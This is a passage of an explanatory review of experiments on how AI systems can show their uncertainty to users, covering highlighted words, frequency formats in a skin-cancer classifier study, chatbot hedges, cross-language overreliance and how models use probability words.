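In the car experiment, the assistant stated its confidence in individual measurements. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) compared this approach with marking larger parts of an answer. They gave 192 Americans, almost all with university degrees and none in medical jobs, eight difficult yes-or-no questions about health. Everyone saw the same answers from GPT-4o mini, four right and four wrong, and could check them through links or a web search.

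Four groups of 48 differed in what they learned about the model's uncertainty:

- The first group saw only the answer.
- The second saw one uncertainty percentage for the whole answer.
- The third saw a diagram of the main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own percentage.
- The fourth saw the answer with a red background behind uncertain words, darker for greater uncertainty.

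| Uncertainty shown for | Right answers rejected | Wrong answers rejected | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 17% | 48% | 66% |
| The whole answer | 23% | 45% | 62% |
| Each argument | 18% | 48% | 65% |
| Each word | 11% | 43% | 65% |

None of the displays helped people reject more of the wrong answers, and accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. (The rejection rates here are worked out from the article's text. One of its tables gives slightly different ones, but those don't show any benefit either.)

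Marking individual words significantly increased agreement with the model, from 67% of all answers to 73%. People rejected fewer right answers, which is useful, but also fewer wrong ones. Villavicencio and colleagues think the marks gave people "local reassurance". A few red words may make the rest of an answer look checked. Some participants said the red words showed them where to look, while others called them "visual noise".

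People who saw the diagram of arguments were less likely to click on a link than people who saw no uncertainty (32% compared with 56%) and less likely to search the web (25% compared with 34%). In the car experiment, by contrast, colours had led people to check more. The researchers suggest that participants judged the answer from the diagram instead of looking for outside evidence. One participant saw no need to verify anything because the tool had summarised "all key information".

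We can't tell how much of this was due to the size of the marked parts, because the groups also saw different kinds of graphics, and the word marks came from token probabilities while the model estimated the other percentages. The researchers also avoided choosing answers with good uncertainty figures, because they wanted to test the kind of figures that current models produce. Such figures are often too low for wrong answers.

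In at least one case, though, the warning was clear. When asked whether Benadryl, an antihistamine, contains more antihistamine than Rhinocort, a steroid nasal spray, the model wrongly answered no. People who saw a percentage for the whole answer were shown an uncertainty of 75%. That figure didn't show them which drug contains more antihistamine, and some of the questions were hard to settle even with a search. One participant reported checking everything carefully and still getting only half of the answers right.

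### Marks on whole claims

Even a well-designed display depends on an uncertainty signal that marks the right parts of the text. Token probabilities are a poor guide when a fact can be worded in many ways. *SpanUQ* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with the sentence "Marie Curie was a Polish physicist who won the Nobel Prize in 1901." "Physicist" is correct but gets a fairly high uncertainty score because the model could easily have chosen another word. The mistake is the year, which should be 1903.

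Zhang and colleagues' method instead scores each piece of text that makes a single claim. In the example, "Polish physicist" gets an uncertainty of 0.08, "the Nobel Prize" 0.12 and "1901" 0.81. They first had models answer the same questions many times and measured how often the other answers failed to support each claim. They then trained a small add-on program to predict this from a model's internal calculations, so that it needs only one answer. In tests on five models, the program gave the less supported of two claims the higher uncertainty about 91% to 94% of the time. These tests measured the quality of the scores, so they don't show whether people would catch more errors with them.

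For the 4Runner, such a program would help if the model sometimes gave the cargo space with the seats up and sometimes with the seats folded. GPT-3.5's conflicting answers suggest that asking the same question repeatedly might well have exposed its mistake. But if a model gives the seats-up figure every time, the program won't mark it.

Users who have learned to check only the red figures may then be less likely to find the mistake than users who see no colours. An assistant could reduce this risk by explaining what the colours mean, for example by saying, "Red figures varied when I repeated the question. I have not checked the others against a source."

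## A skin-cancer classifier's confidence given as a frequency

Red and green figures show only whether an AI system's confidence is above or below a cut-off. A number can show how high the confidence is, either as a percentage or as a frequency such as "right 7 times out of 10". *Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (Cao, Liu and Huang, 2024) compared the two formats in a skin-cancer experiment.

The study's AI system was a classifier, a program that sorts images into categories, here cancer and benign. It gave each category a probability, and the higher of the two was its confidence in its verdict. The participants were 50 adults, mostly young and well educated, with no training in diagnosing skin cancer. After learning the main warning signs, each judged 15 photographs, 3 of melanoma (a dangerous skin cancer) and 12 of harmless moles. For each photograph, they gave a verdict, rated their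 confidence from 0 to 100, saw the classifier's verdict and decided again. The classifier classified 12 of the 15 correctly.

The researchers randomly assigned people to one of four displays:

- the verdict alone
- the verdict with a raw percentage, such as "AI Confidence: 82"
- the verdict with a calibrated percentage, such as "AI Confidence: 72"
- the verdict with a calibrated frequency, a sentence about 100 similar images

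The raw percentages were too high, averaging 88% over the 15 images, while the classifier got 80% of them right. The researchers adjusted the percentages to fit the classifier's record better, which lowered the average to 80%. On a test set of 50 images, the adjustment cut the average gap between stated and actual probability from 11 percentage points to 6, so even the adjusted figures were approximate.

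### The arithmetic behind "51 out of the 72"

When the calibrated confidence was 72%, people in the frequency group read that in 100 "samples like this", the "AI would predict 72 to be benign", and that 51 of those 72 would actually be benign. The researchers had multiplied by the confidence twice:

100 × 0.72 = 72 images called benign

72 × 0.72 ≈ 51.8 of these really benign

(The sentence has 51 instead of 52, perhaps because the program dropped the decimals or the confidence was slightly below 72%.)

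This looks like the natural frequencies used for test results, but it doesn't describe the classifier. By similar images, the researchers meant images with the same score. The classifier calls an image benign whenever that is the more likely category, so it would call all 100 of these images benign and be right about 72 of them. The second multiplication is correct only for a classifier that draws lots, calling each image benign with a probability of 72%:

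| Out of 100 images with this score | Really benign | Really cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawing lots: called benign | 52 | 20 | 72 |
| Drawing lots: called cancer | 20 | 8 | 28 |
| Actual classifier: called benign | 72 | 28 | 100 |

A classifier that drew lots would be right about 60 of the 100 images, compared with 72 for the actual one.

A participant might instead take "samples like this" to mean photographs that look alike, some of which the classifier calls cancer. The sentence is still wrong. Suppose that, of 100 such images, 80 each have an 85% chance of being benign and 20 each have a 20% chance, for an average of 72%. The classifier would call the 80 benign, and 68 of them (85%) would be. Whenever some of the images fall below the cut-off for being called benign, the rest must average more than 72%.

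A reader who divides 51 by 72 gets 71%, which is close to the calibrated confidence, but one who compares 51 with 100 may conclude that the AI is hardly better than a coin toss. A clearer version would be: "The AI calls every image with this score benign. Of 100 such images, about 72 are benign and 28 are cancer." This version also includes the 28 cancers the AI would miss, the number that matters most to someone worried about a mole.

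### Following the AI's confidence and following its errors

People's first verdict differed from the classifier's in 375 of 750 cases. They switched to its verdict in 200 of these.

| Display | Disagreements | Did people switch more when the AI was more confident? | Switched to a wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict alone | 76 | No sign of it (p = .616) | 8 of 18 (44%) |
| Raw percentage | 91 | No sign of it (p = .968) | 12 of 24 (50%) |
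| Calibrated percentage | 105 | No sign of it (p = .796) | 14 of 23 (61%) |
| Calibrated frequency | 103 | Yes (p < .001) | 12 of 21 (57%) |

Only the people who saw the frequency switched verdicts more often when the AI was more confident. Those who saw percentages seem to have made little use of them. But people who saw the frequency still switched to wrong verdicts, and the four groups did not differ significantly in this (p = .722).

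Cao and colleagues write in their discussion that people switched to wrong verdicts 73% of the time, but their counts add up to 46 of 86, or 53%. The 73% matches the share of all wrong verdicts that people ended up accepting (109 of 150), which includes those they had agreed with from the start. People also switched to right verdicts 53% of the time (154 of 289), so across the four groups combined they were no better than chance at telling which verdicts to adopt.

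The three images that the classifier got wrong help to explain why people could follow its confidence and still follow its errors. (The counts are worked out from the published percentages.)

| Classifier's mistake | Raw confidence | People right at first | People right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma called benign | 94% | 43 of 50 | 23 of 50 |
| Mole called cancer | 82% | 37 of 50 | 16 of 50 |
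| Mole called cancer | 64% | 6 of 50 | 2 of 50 |

Half of the 86 chances to resist a wrong verdict came from a melanoma that the classifier called benign, with more confidence than it had in its average verdict. Calibration lowered that confidence from 94% to about 85%, so by the researchers' formula, the frequency group would have read that 72 of 85 such images were benign. Someone who followed the AI's confidence closely would have accepted the verdict. The wrong verdict with the lowest confidence gave only six people a chance to resist it, because the other 44 had made the same mistake themselves.

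Confident errors also misled people in an experiment reported in *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles with answers from a simulated AI system, half of them wrong, and described its confidence as high, medium or low. When confidence was high for right answers and low for wrong ones, seeing the advice raised people's accuracy by 20 percentage points. When this was reversed, accuracy rose by only 2 points, and people tended to accept the confident wrong answers.

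People's ratings of their own confidence in the skin experiment give the frequency format some further support. In the 68 cases where someone first agreed with the AI and ended up with a wrong answer, average confidence rose by 13 points among people who saw the verdict alone and by 10 points among those shown the raw percentage, but fell by 2.5 points among those shown the frequency. When people agreed with the AI and were right, confidence rose in every group.

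However, 43 of the 68 cases involved a single image, the mole that the classifier called cancer with 64% confidence. Of the 44 people who first made that mistake, only one, in the frequency group, corrected it. Even in that group, doubt seldom led anyone to reject the classifier's verdict.

### How far to trust the frequency result

Only about a dozen people saw each display. The frequency group's 103 disagreements averaged roughly eight per person, and one person's answers tend to be alike, so they are weaker evidence than 103 answers from different people. Cao and colleagues fitted a separate regression for each group and mention no adjustment for repeated answers. Two or three people who strictly followed the numbers could have produced much of the pattern.

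The researchers also did not test whether the link between confidence and switching was stronger when confidence was shown as a frequency than when it was shown as percentages. A significant result in one group but not the other doesn't establish a difference between them, although the contrast here is so large that a direct test might well have confirmed one.

A later analysis in the same article did adjust for repeated answers, but it tested what made people switch more often overall. Compared with the verdict alone, the calibrated percentage raised the odds of switching about fourfold. The frequency's effect was smaller and not significant (p = .143). The calibrated percentage may therefore have made people more willing to follow the AI whether or not it was confident.

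The finding about wrong verdicts is even less certain. Even if giving confidence as a frequency really halved switching to wrong verdicts, from 50% to 25%, a comparison of two groups with 21 cases each would miss the effect more often than not. The experiment gives no evidence that the frequency helps people catch errors, but it can't rule out a substantial benefit.

It is also unclear whether counts made the difference, because the percentage groups saw only a label and a number, while the frequency group read a sentence about how often the AI would be right. A sentence with a percentage, such as "About 72% of images with this score are benign", might have worked just as well. People rated their understanding of the frequency at 3.5 out of 5, compared with 3.3 for the raw percentage and 3.8 for the calibrated one, but these differences were not significant.

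The faulty arithmetic may even have helped. When the calibrated confidence rises 13 points, from 72% to 85%, the last count in the sentence rises by 21, from 51 to 72. The frequency group thus saw larger differences between confident and unconfident verdicts. The corrected sentence would show only the 13-point difference, so people might respond to it less strongly.

### Two experiments on guessing incomes

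*Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) describes an earlier experiment that used a simpler frequency. In it, 72 online workers used facts such as age, education and occupation to guess whether people in the 1994 American census earned more than $50,000 a year, then chose between their own answer and an AI model's. Half of them also read how many times out of 10 the model was right about similar people, which avoids the second multiplication.

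People who saw the model's confidence chose its answer more often when that confidence was above 80%. The display made little difference below that level. For people who did not see the confidence, it had no significant effect on how often they chose the model's answer. Zhang and colleagues call the result better trust calibration, meaning that people relied on the model more when it was more likely to be right. They accounted for repeated answers from the same person, so this is firmer evidence that people can use confidence given as a frequency. But nobody saw a percentage, so the experiment can't show that the frequency format was responsible.

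Showing the model's confidence as a frequency did not make people's final answers more accurate. The model was right 75% of the time and people on their own 65%, and the cases that were hard for the model were also hard for people. If the model is 55% confident, doubting it helps only when the user's own answer is more than 55% likely to be right, and on the hardest cases it usually wasn't. When the model was very confident, people seldom disagreed with it, so the display had few answers to change.

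*Are You Really Sure?* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2024) used the same kind of task with 94 people and 20 cases. The model's confidence averaged 90% in half of the cases, where it was right 9 times out of 10, and 60% in the other half, where it was right 6 times out of 10. People who saw the confidence scores over-relied on the model less than those who saw only its answers, but under-relied on it more, and the two groups' accuracy did not differ significantly. Although the scores were well calibrated, they seem to have worked much like the stern warning in the made-up example. Ma and colleagues suggest that the scores reminded people that the model could be wrong, so they relied on it less.

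The two experiments had conflicting results on whether showing confidence makes people follow an AI model more or less overall. People in the earlier experiment practised on 20 cases and learned after each one whether they and the model had been right, while people in the later one practised on only two. People who have repeatedly seen a model succeed may take a high score as a reason to trust it, whereas newcomers may mainly notice low scores. This explanation is only a guess, because the experiments also differed in how they showed confidence.

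### The user's own confidence

To use an AI system's confidence well, people have to compare it with their own. On a yes-or-no question, someone who is 70% sure of one answer should generally switch if a well-calibrated system is 85% sure of the other, and keep their answer if it is only 60% sure. This comparison fails if the person's "70%" answers are right only half the time.

In the skin experiment, each extra point of initial confidence, on a scale from 0 to 100, lowered the odds of switching by about 4%. But people's confidence was a poor guide to whether they were right. They were most confident, at 71 on average, about a mole that 47 of the 50 wrongly called cancer. The classifier correctly called it benign with a raw confidence that rounded to 100%, yet 22 people still gave the wrong final answer.

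Fear of missing a cancer probably played a part. People initially called 59% of the images cancer, although only 20% were, and they were less willing to change a verdict of cancer than a verdict of benign. The instructions included the statistic that 1 in 5 Americans develop skin cancer during their lives. That lifetime risk isn't a base rate for photographed moles, although it happens to match the share of cancers in the experiment.

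Ma and colleagues found that the worse people's confidence matched their accuracy, the more they under-relied (a correlation of 0.40) and over-relied (0.34) on AI advice. In a separate study without AI advice, they tried three ways to improve the match. One group had to explain why their answers might be wrong, another could bet on their answers, and a third learned after each answer whether it was right and whether they had been too confident. The explanations and the feedback improved the match, but people found the explanations more demanding and liked them less.

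In a final study with AI advice, better-calibrated self-confidence made people more willing to accept the AI's right answers and improved their accuracy, but it did not make them better at rejecting its wrong answers. An assistant could easily ask users why their own guess might be wrong, but it could seldom give them feedback on that guess, because it would need to know the right answer.

Experts may also miss a classifier's errors. In a small test in *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026), experts saw blood-cell images with a classifier's verdicts and uncertainty scores. They agreed with its wrong verdicts in 12 of 30 responses. Some of those verdicts had low uncertainty scores, which gave the experts no warning.

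### Numbers, traffic lights and language models

Later articles describe the skin experiment differently. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) cites it as evidence that a frequency format helps people adjust their reliance appropriately. This describes the switching result fairly, but a developer could take it to mean that the format helps people reject wrong verdicts. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Based Decision Support Systems* (Markus, Borowski and Isenhardt, 2026) calls the evidence for frequencies inconclusive, which better fits the two results taken together.

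Markus and colleagues compared decimals with traffic lights instead. They asked 104 people to choose replies to customers' emails, with an AI system ranking eight possible replies for each. The system ranked the right reply second for two of the ten emails. In one of these, the first two replies scored 0.50 and 0.24, and the lights showed yellow and red. Of the people who saw decimals, 96% chose correctly, compared with 84% of those who saw lights. In the other, the scores were 0.57 and 0.43, and both lights were yellow. Only 66% of the people who saw decimals chose correctly this time, compared with 88% of those who saw lights.

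The researchers think the red light discouraged people from choosing the right reply to the first email, while the two yellow lights made them consider both replies to the second. If so, a display can help people catch an error by encouraging them to consider the right alternative. A single confidence figure for the system's top answer, whether a percentage or a frequency, doesn't show the alternatives.

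No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have tested a frequency format with a language model. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) compares percentages, labels and ordinary sentences in chatbots, and Villavicencio and colleagues used percentages and colours for their health questions.

A frequency would also be harder to produce for an assistant than for the skin classifier. The classifier always answers the same question, so its developers can collect images with the same score and count how many are benign. An assistant answers questions about subjects as different as drugs, cars and elections, so before it could write "Of 100 answers like this one, about 72 are right", its developers would have to check many answers and decide which ones count as alike (the reference-class problem). A figure based mostly on easy questions about common drugs could be far too high for a hard question about a rare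 drug.

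## Chatbot answers with hedges or confidence percentages

A chatbot can express doubt more simply than with a frequency. It can open with a hedge such as "I'm not sure, but", or its developers can print a label or percentage under the answer. *When Should I Trust This?*, published in October 2026, describes an experiment on such signals with 5,151 American adults who used AI at least once a month. Each participant saw a screenshot of one chatbot answer and rated its accuracy from 1 ("completely inaccurate") to 5 ("completely accurate"). Wrong answers received an average rating of 3.63, and right answers 3.78.

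The screenshots showed a question about a houseplant, a physics problem or a blood-pressure drug, with a right or wrong answer. The researchers randomly assigned people to one of six displays:

- the answer alone
- a label for high or low confidence
- the same label in a larger speech bubble
- a percentage, either 85% or 30%
- icons for sources
- icons for sources, plus a sentence expressing high or low confidence

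People had to look at the screenshot for at least 30 seconds before rating the chatbot. They then learned whether its answer was right and rated the chatbot again.

### A physics answer with the wrong formula

The physics problem asked how fast a 2 kg block accelerates when a force of 4 newtons pushes it across a frictionless surface. Newton's second law states that force equals mass times acceleration, so the right answer divided the force by the mass:

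4 / 2 = 2 metres per second squared

The wrong answer gave the law as "acceleration equals mass times force" and multiplied instead:

4 × 2 = 8 metres per second squared

A reader could catch this error without looking anything up. If the wrong formula were true, the same push would accelerate a heavy block more than a light one, and a full shopping trolley would be easier to get moving than an empty one.

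Yet among people who saw some sign of the chatbot's confidence, the physics answers averaged 3.75, although about half of them used the wrong formula. The gardening answers averaged 3.73 and the medical ones 3.60. The gap between right and wrong answers, 0.155 points overall, did not differ significantly between topics. Even if people had rated right and wrong answers identically for the other two topics, the gap for physics would have been less than half a point:

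3 × 0.155 ≈ 0.47

If noticing the error lowered a person's rating by two points, a gap of that size would mean fewer than a quarter of people noticed it. The rest may not have checked the formula or remembered enough physics to spot the error.

The drug answer was harder to check. The wrong version gave the starting dose of labetalol as 500 mg twice a day instead of 100 mg, and raised the later doses to match. A reader would have needed the leaflet or a pharmacist to find the mistake, as with other wrong input figures.

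### Confidence assigned at random

The confidence signals changed people's ratings about as much as the answers' correctness did. Answers shown with high confidence averaged 3.77 and those shown with low confidence 3.62. Right and wrong answers had the same averages, 3.77 and 3.62, in the same group of participants. The two effects did not interact significantly, so they can roughly be added. A wrong answer shown with high confidence would then look about as accurate as a right answer shown with low confidence.

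The researchers assigned high and low confidence without regard to whether the answer was right, so about half of the answers marked "85%" were wrong and about half of those marked "30%" were right. Nobody could have used these figures to find the errors, so the experiment can't show what a calibrated signal would do. As a rough estimate, adding the two effects suggests that right answers with high confidence would score about 0.3 points more than wrong answers with low confidence, a small difference on a five-point scale.

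Even answers with low confidence scored above the midpoint of 3, although someone who took "30%" as the chance that an answer was right should have expected that answer to be wrong.

People trusted the chatbot slightly more when it showed its confidence as a label rather than a percentage, but no two displays differed significantly in how accurate people thought the answer was. The article concludes that confidence signals had weaker effects on medical answers, but its tests of the accuracy ratings found no significant difference between topics.

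People's trust fell by 1.42 points on average when they learned that the answer was wrong, and rose by 0.45 when they learned that it was right. Trust fell further when the wrong answer had been given with high confidence, so the researchers suggest that developers err on the side of showing low confidence. That might protect a chatbot's reputation, but it would also make users doubt its right answers more.

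Participants saw only a picture of a conversation, so they couldn't open a source or ask a follow-up question. Nothing depended on their rating, and people may read more carefully when they are about to take the drug themselves.

### What users think "85% confident" means

Before the experiment, the researchers interviewed eight American AI users aged 16 to 29 and showed them a chatbot's answers about a drug's side effects, some with a confidence percentage. All eight wanted to know how confident the chatbot was, but they disagreed about what the percentage meant. Several changed their interpretation during the interview.

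| Meaning given to "85% confident" | What a reader might conclude |
|---|---|
| The answer has an 85% chance of being right | It could be wrong, so an important answer needs checking |
| 85% of the answer is accurate | The main point is probably right, with a few wrong details |
| 85% of the answer comes from the cited source | It is as reliable as the source |
| The AI has already checked the answer | There is no need to check it again |

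Researchers normally use "confidence" to mean only the first of these. The last could make people less likely to catch an error. One participant said of a very confident chatbot, "you double-checked, you verified. So I wouldn't need to do that".

Most of the eight preferred percentages to labels because numbers seemed more exact. Others found percentages vague without an explanation of how the chatbot had calculated them. One participant suggested marking the doubtful parts of the answer, much as the assistant in the car experiment coloured individual figures.

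The researchers also surveyed 1,000 American AI users. About 79% said it was important to know when a chatbot was unsure about health, compared with 59% for everyday questions such as recipes. But asking the chatbot about its confidence was among the least common ways of checking an answer. People more often searched online or looked at the chatbot's sources.

About 96% of survey respondents said they checked answers at least some of the time, and 81% had noticed at least one wrong answer in the past month. The survey could count only errors people had noticed, and the experiment suggests they miss many others.

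### "I'm not sure, but..."

A hedge can help people avoid errors even when it is unrelated to whether the answer is right, as long as they can look the answer up. In *I'm Not Sure, But* (2024), Kim, Liao and colleagues asked 404 American online workers eight difficult yes-or-no questions about medicine. All of them could search the web, and most also saw answers from an AI search engine, four right and four wrong, with links to sources.

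One group saw plain answers. Two other groups saw hedges on a randomly chosen half of the answers. One of these groups saw first-person hedges, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems", and the other saw impersonal hedges, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". A fourth group worked without the AI.

| Group | Agreed with the AI's answer | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Plain answers | 80.9% | 63.9% |
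| First-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| Impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |

First-person hedges significantly reduced agreement and raised accuracy. The figures are estimates that allow for differences between people and between questions. The study analyzed right and wrong AI answers separately to see where the improvement came from. The rejection rates below are calculated from the reported accuracy.

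| Answers shown | Right answers rejected | Wrong answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Plain-answer group | 12% | 33% |
| First-person group, without a hedge | 8% | 44% |
| First-person group, with a hedge | 11% | 52% |
| Impersonal group, without a hedge | 5% | 33% |
| Impersonal group, with a hedge | 17% | 48% |

In the first-person group, a hedge increased rejections of wrong answers by 8 percentage points and of right answers by only 3, even though the hedges were random and so gave no information about which answers were wrong. If the hedges had simply made people more suspicious, as the stern warning did in the made-up example, rejections of right answers should have risen more.

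Web searches probably explain much of this. People in that group reported searching for 34% of the hedged answers and 23% of the others. Someone who searches because of a hedge can confirm a correct answer and keep it. In Bo and colleagues' experiment with highlighted LSAT advice, participants had no outside sources, and highlighting made them more suspicious of both good and bad advice.

The first-person group also rejected more of the unhedged wrong answers than the plain-answer group did (44% and 33%). Seeing some hedges may have made people more careful with every answer. Within the first-person group, overall accuracy was about the same for hedged and unhedged answers (75.7% and 73.6%).

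### First-person and impersonal wording

The evidence that a first-person hedge ("I'm not sure") helps users catch more errors than an impersonal one ("It's not clear") is weak. Kim and colleagues conclude that the wording matters because only the first-person hedge had significant effects on agreement and accuracy compared with plain answers. But the two hedged groups did not differ significantly from each other on either measure. When the researchers compared hedged and unhedged answers within each group, agreement fell from 84.7% to 70.9% with the impersonal hedge and from 79.5% to 73.4% with the first-person hedge, and the first-person drop was not significant.

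When asked why the AI expressed uncertainty, 21% of people who saw first-person hedges blamed the AI's own limitations, compared with 7% of those who saw impersonal ones. People who saw impersonal hedges more often blamed conflicting information or a hard question. A reader who blames the AI has a clearer reason to check other sources than one who thinks nobody knows the answer.

A few participants thought a hedge was there to protect the company from blame or to make the AI seem thoughtful, which could lead them to ignore it.

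First-person hedges also made people less willing to use the system again. Willingness averaged 2.91 out of 5 for first-person hedges, compared with 3.25 for plain answers and 3.36 for impersonal hedges. A developer who judged hedges by customer satisfaction might therefore remove first-person hedges, even though they have the best evidence of improving accuracy.

Much of the over-reliance remained when the AI hedged. Even with a first-person hedge, people accepted 48% of the wrong answers. The group without AI answered those questions correctly 65% of the time, so people would have done better on them without the AI. This comparison is unfavorable to the AI because the researchers had chosen questions so that it would be wrong on half of them. On the questions the AI got right, it did help. People who saw unhedged answers were correct 88.5% of the time, compared with 77.9% for people without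 AI.

### The model's confidence and the reader's confidence

A useful hedge would appear mainly on answers that are likely to be wrong. Language models have some of the information needed for this, but readers can't see it in the models' normal answers. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) compared the confidence of three models, including GPT-3.5 and a version of GPT-4o, with readers' estimates. They calculated confidence from token probabilities. For multiple-choice questions, they used the probability of the chosen letter. For trivia questions, they asked the model whether its own answer was true and used the probability of "true".

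In the first experiment, 122 people read the models' ordinary explanations and estimated the chance that each answer was right. Across all pairs of one right and one wrong answer, the models were more confident in the right one about 75% to 78% of the time. Readers gave the right one a higher chance 59% to 60% of the time, and guessing would have given 50%.

Readers also generally thought the models were right more often than they were. The researchers had deliberately included many questions the models were unsure about, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time. People used to better answers could easily have expected too much.

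A second experiment, with 179 people, varied the wording and length of the explanations. Readers gave the lowest estimates when an answer began with "I am not sure", higher ones for "I am somewhat sure", and the highest for "I am sure". Longer explanations also raised their estimates but did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. A long answer can therefore weaken the effect of a hedge.

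The researchers then asked what would happen if the wording matched the model's confidence. Their rule used "not sure" below one confidence level, "sure" above a higher one, and "somewhat sure" in between. They kept only the existing ratings in which the wording happened to follow the rule, and didn't test it on new people. In those ratings, readers' estimates were closer to the models' actual accuracy and better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

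This is better evidence for calibrated hedges than the experiments with random signals. But when people had to answer the multiple-choice questions themselves, matching the wording to the model's confidence did not make them more accurate. Across all the multiple-choice experiments, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answer would have been right 39% of the time. Knowing that an answer was doubtful did not tell them which of the other three options was correct.

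Kim and colleagues' participants could search the web, which may be why hedges improved their answers. A chatbot can make its hedge more useful by also naming what to check, as in "I'm not sure about the starting dose, so compare it with the leaflet".

Telling a model to sound unsure can also make a correct explanation wrong. Steyvers and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 what two carts have in common immediately after one hits the other and sticks to it. It correctly answered "velocity". When they told it to express doubt, it added that the carts might not be moving in the same direction, which is impossible if they are stuck together. Developers could avoid this by adding a separate sentence about confidence after the model writes its explanation.

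### Hedges in other languages

The same hedge can convey less doubt in one language than in another. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025), Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou recruited 45 people fluent in English and French, 45 in English and German, and 45 in English and Japanese. Each person saw 60 hard geography questions, half in English and half in their other language. For each question, they saw only the beginning of an AI's answer, such as "I think it's...", and chose whether to rely on the AI or look the answer up.

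The researchers separately had GPT-4o answer thousands of exam questions and state its certainty in words. They then multiplied how often people relied on confident wording by how often GPT-4o's confidently worded answers were wrong:

| Language | People relied on confident wording | Confidently worded answers that were wrong | Estimated over-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 66.3% | 11.3% | 7.5% |
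| French | 54.5% | 16.0% | 8.7% |
| German | 61.9% | 15.4% | 9.5% |
| Japanese | 78.9% | 14.9% | 11.7% |

The last column is the estimated share of confidently worded answers that would be both wrong and accepted. The estimate assumes people rely on wrong answers as often as right ones. Participants never saw a complete answer, so they had no chance to notice a mistake in it.

Japanese had the highest estimate even though GPT-4o hedged most often in that language. In Japanese, 59% of its expressions of certainty were weak, such as "I think". Japanese speakers commonly use such phrases, so a listener may hear politeness or habit instead of doubt. The bilingual participants were more willing to rely on hedged answers in Japanese than in English. A developer who tests a hedge only in English can't assume a translation will have the same effect.

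Leaving out expressions of certainty doesn't solve the problem. Rathi and colleagues note that people tend to rely on answers with no such expressions even more than on confidently worded ones, so a chatbot that gives no sign of doubt may seem very sure.

### Whether models use probability words as people do

People disagree about what "unlikely" and "possible" mean, and language models add to the misunderstanding. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (August 2026), Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic asked 19 models to give a number from 0 to 100 for each of 11 expressions. They compared the answers with averages from an older review of 20 studies of people.

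The models ranked the probability words in the same order as people did and agreed with them on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain", but gave most of the others higher probabilities than people did. The gap was largest for "possible", which the models put at about 51% and people put at about 37% on average. The human average is misleading because people tend to take "possible" to mean either almost no chance or about 50%.

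The percentages assigned to "likely" and "unlikely" would add up to 100 if the words were exact opposites, but they add up to about 85 for people and 96 for the models.

Suppose a model estimates that 25% of patients get a side effect and calls it "unlikely", but a patient takes that word to mean 15% (both numbers are invented). The patient will underestimate the risk even if the model's estimate is correct. Petridis and colleagues suspected that the models' numbers were especially high for negative words such as "unlikely", but the extra difference was only about 2 points and could be due to chance.

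A model that gives a word a higher number than people do will not necessarily choose that word for higher probabilities. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, July 2026) tested how nine models choose words for probabilities. Each model received 100 estimates of a risk and had to choose from seven phrases, ranging from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". Compared with ranges set by experts, the models tended to choose words that made the event sound too likely, the opposite of the error in the side-effect example. The two studies used different models and standards, so we can't yet say whether chatbots usually make events sound too likely or too unlikely.

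GPT-5.4, the most advanced of the nine models, made almost no such error. It scored 0.96 on a 0-to-1 measure of whether a model uses stronger words for higher probabilities, and the next best model scored 0.78.

The models did much worse at describing how uncertain the risk estimate was, using phrases from "completely uncertain" to "completely certain". GPT-5.4 scored 0.37, or 0.57 with a different measure of uncertainty. The models mostly chose middling phrases such as "somewhat certain", whether the estimates were close together or spread out. They had trouble choosing the words even when they were given the correct most likely risk and strength of the evidence, which did not improve their scores. Newer models may do better.

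### Words that don't match a model's record

Cerda-Mardini and colleagues' models described someone else's predictions. When a model describes confidence in its own answers, readers also need to know how often those answers are right. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, published in October, compared GPT-4o's wording with its record on science questions. They calculated the value for each phrase that best predicted which answers were right, and compared these with what people take the phrases to mean:

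| Phrase | Meaning for people | Value fitted to GPT-4o's answers |
|---|---|---|
| "Almost certain" | 92% | 68% |
| "Very likely" | 85% | 36% |
| "Likely" | 66% | 0% |
| "I think" | 63% | 71% |

These values don't show how GPT-4o would define the phrases if asked. GPT-4o was also one of the 19 models in Petridis and colleagues' test, and most of those models gave numbers fairly close to people's. A model can apparently define a phrase much as people do and still use it for answers that are right far less often than that definition implies.

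The fitted values suggest that answers with "very likely" are less reliable than answers with "I think", the reverse of what readers would expect. However, these values are rough. Duan and colleagues calculated them from 300 questions in each set and acknowledge that values for rare phrases are unstable. The 0% for "likely" may come from only a few answers. GPT-4o is also an old model, and the researchers had instructed it to use such phrases.

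The mismatch between what people take a chatbot's phrases to mean and how often it is right can make those phrases useless as a guide to errors. On one set of school maths problems, GPT-4o's phrases, read with their usual human meanings, did worse than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. Assigning the phrases probabilities fitted to GPT-4o's record did better than chance, but readers don't know those probabilities.

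### Giving a word and a number together

None of these three papers tested a word and a number together on readers, but their results support using both to describe a risk. "Unlikely (about 25 in 100 patients)" is harder to misunderstand than "unlikely" alone, and the word still helps readers who find numbers difficult. Developers could also write a fixed table that assigns a word to each range of probabilities, so the model doesn't have to choose the word.

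If an assistant writes "unlikely (about 75 in 100 patients)", a reader can see that something is wrong because the word contradicts the number. As with comparisons added to news figures, this works only if the assistant produces the word and the number separately. If it uses a table to convert a wrong number into a word, the word will match the wrong number.

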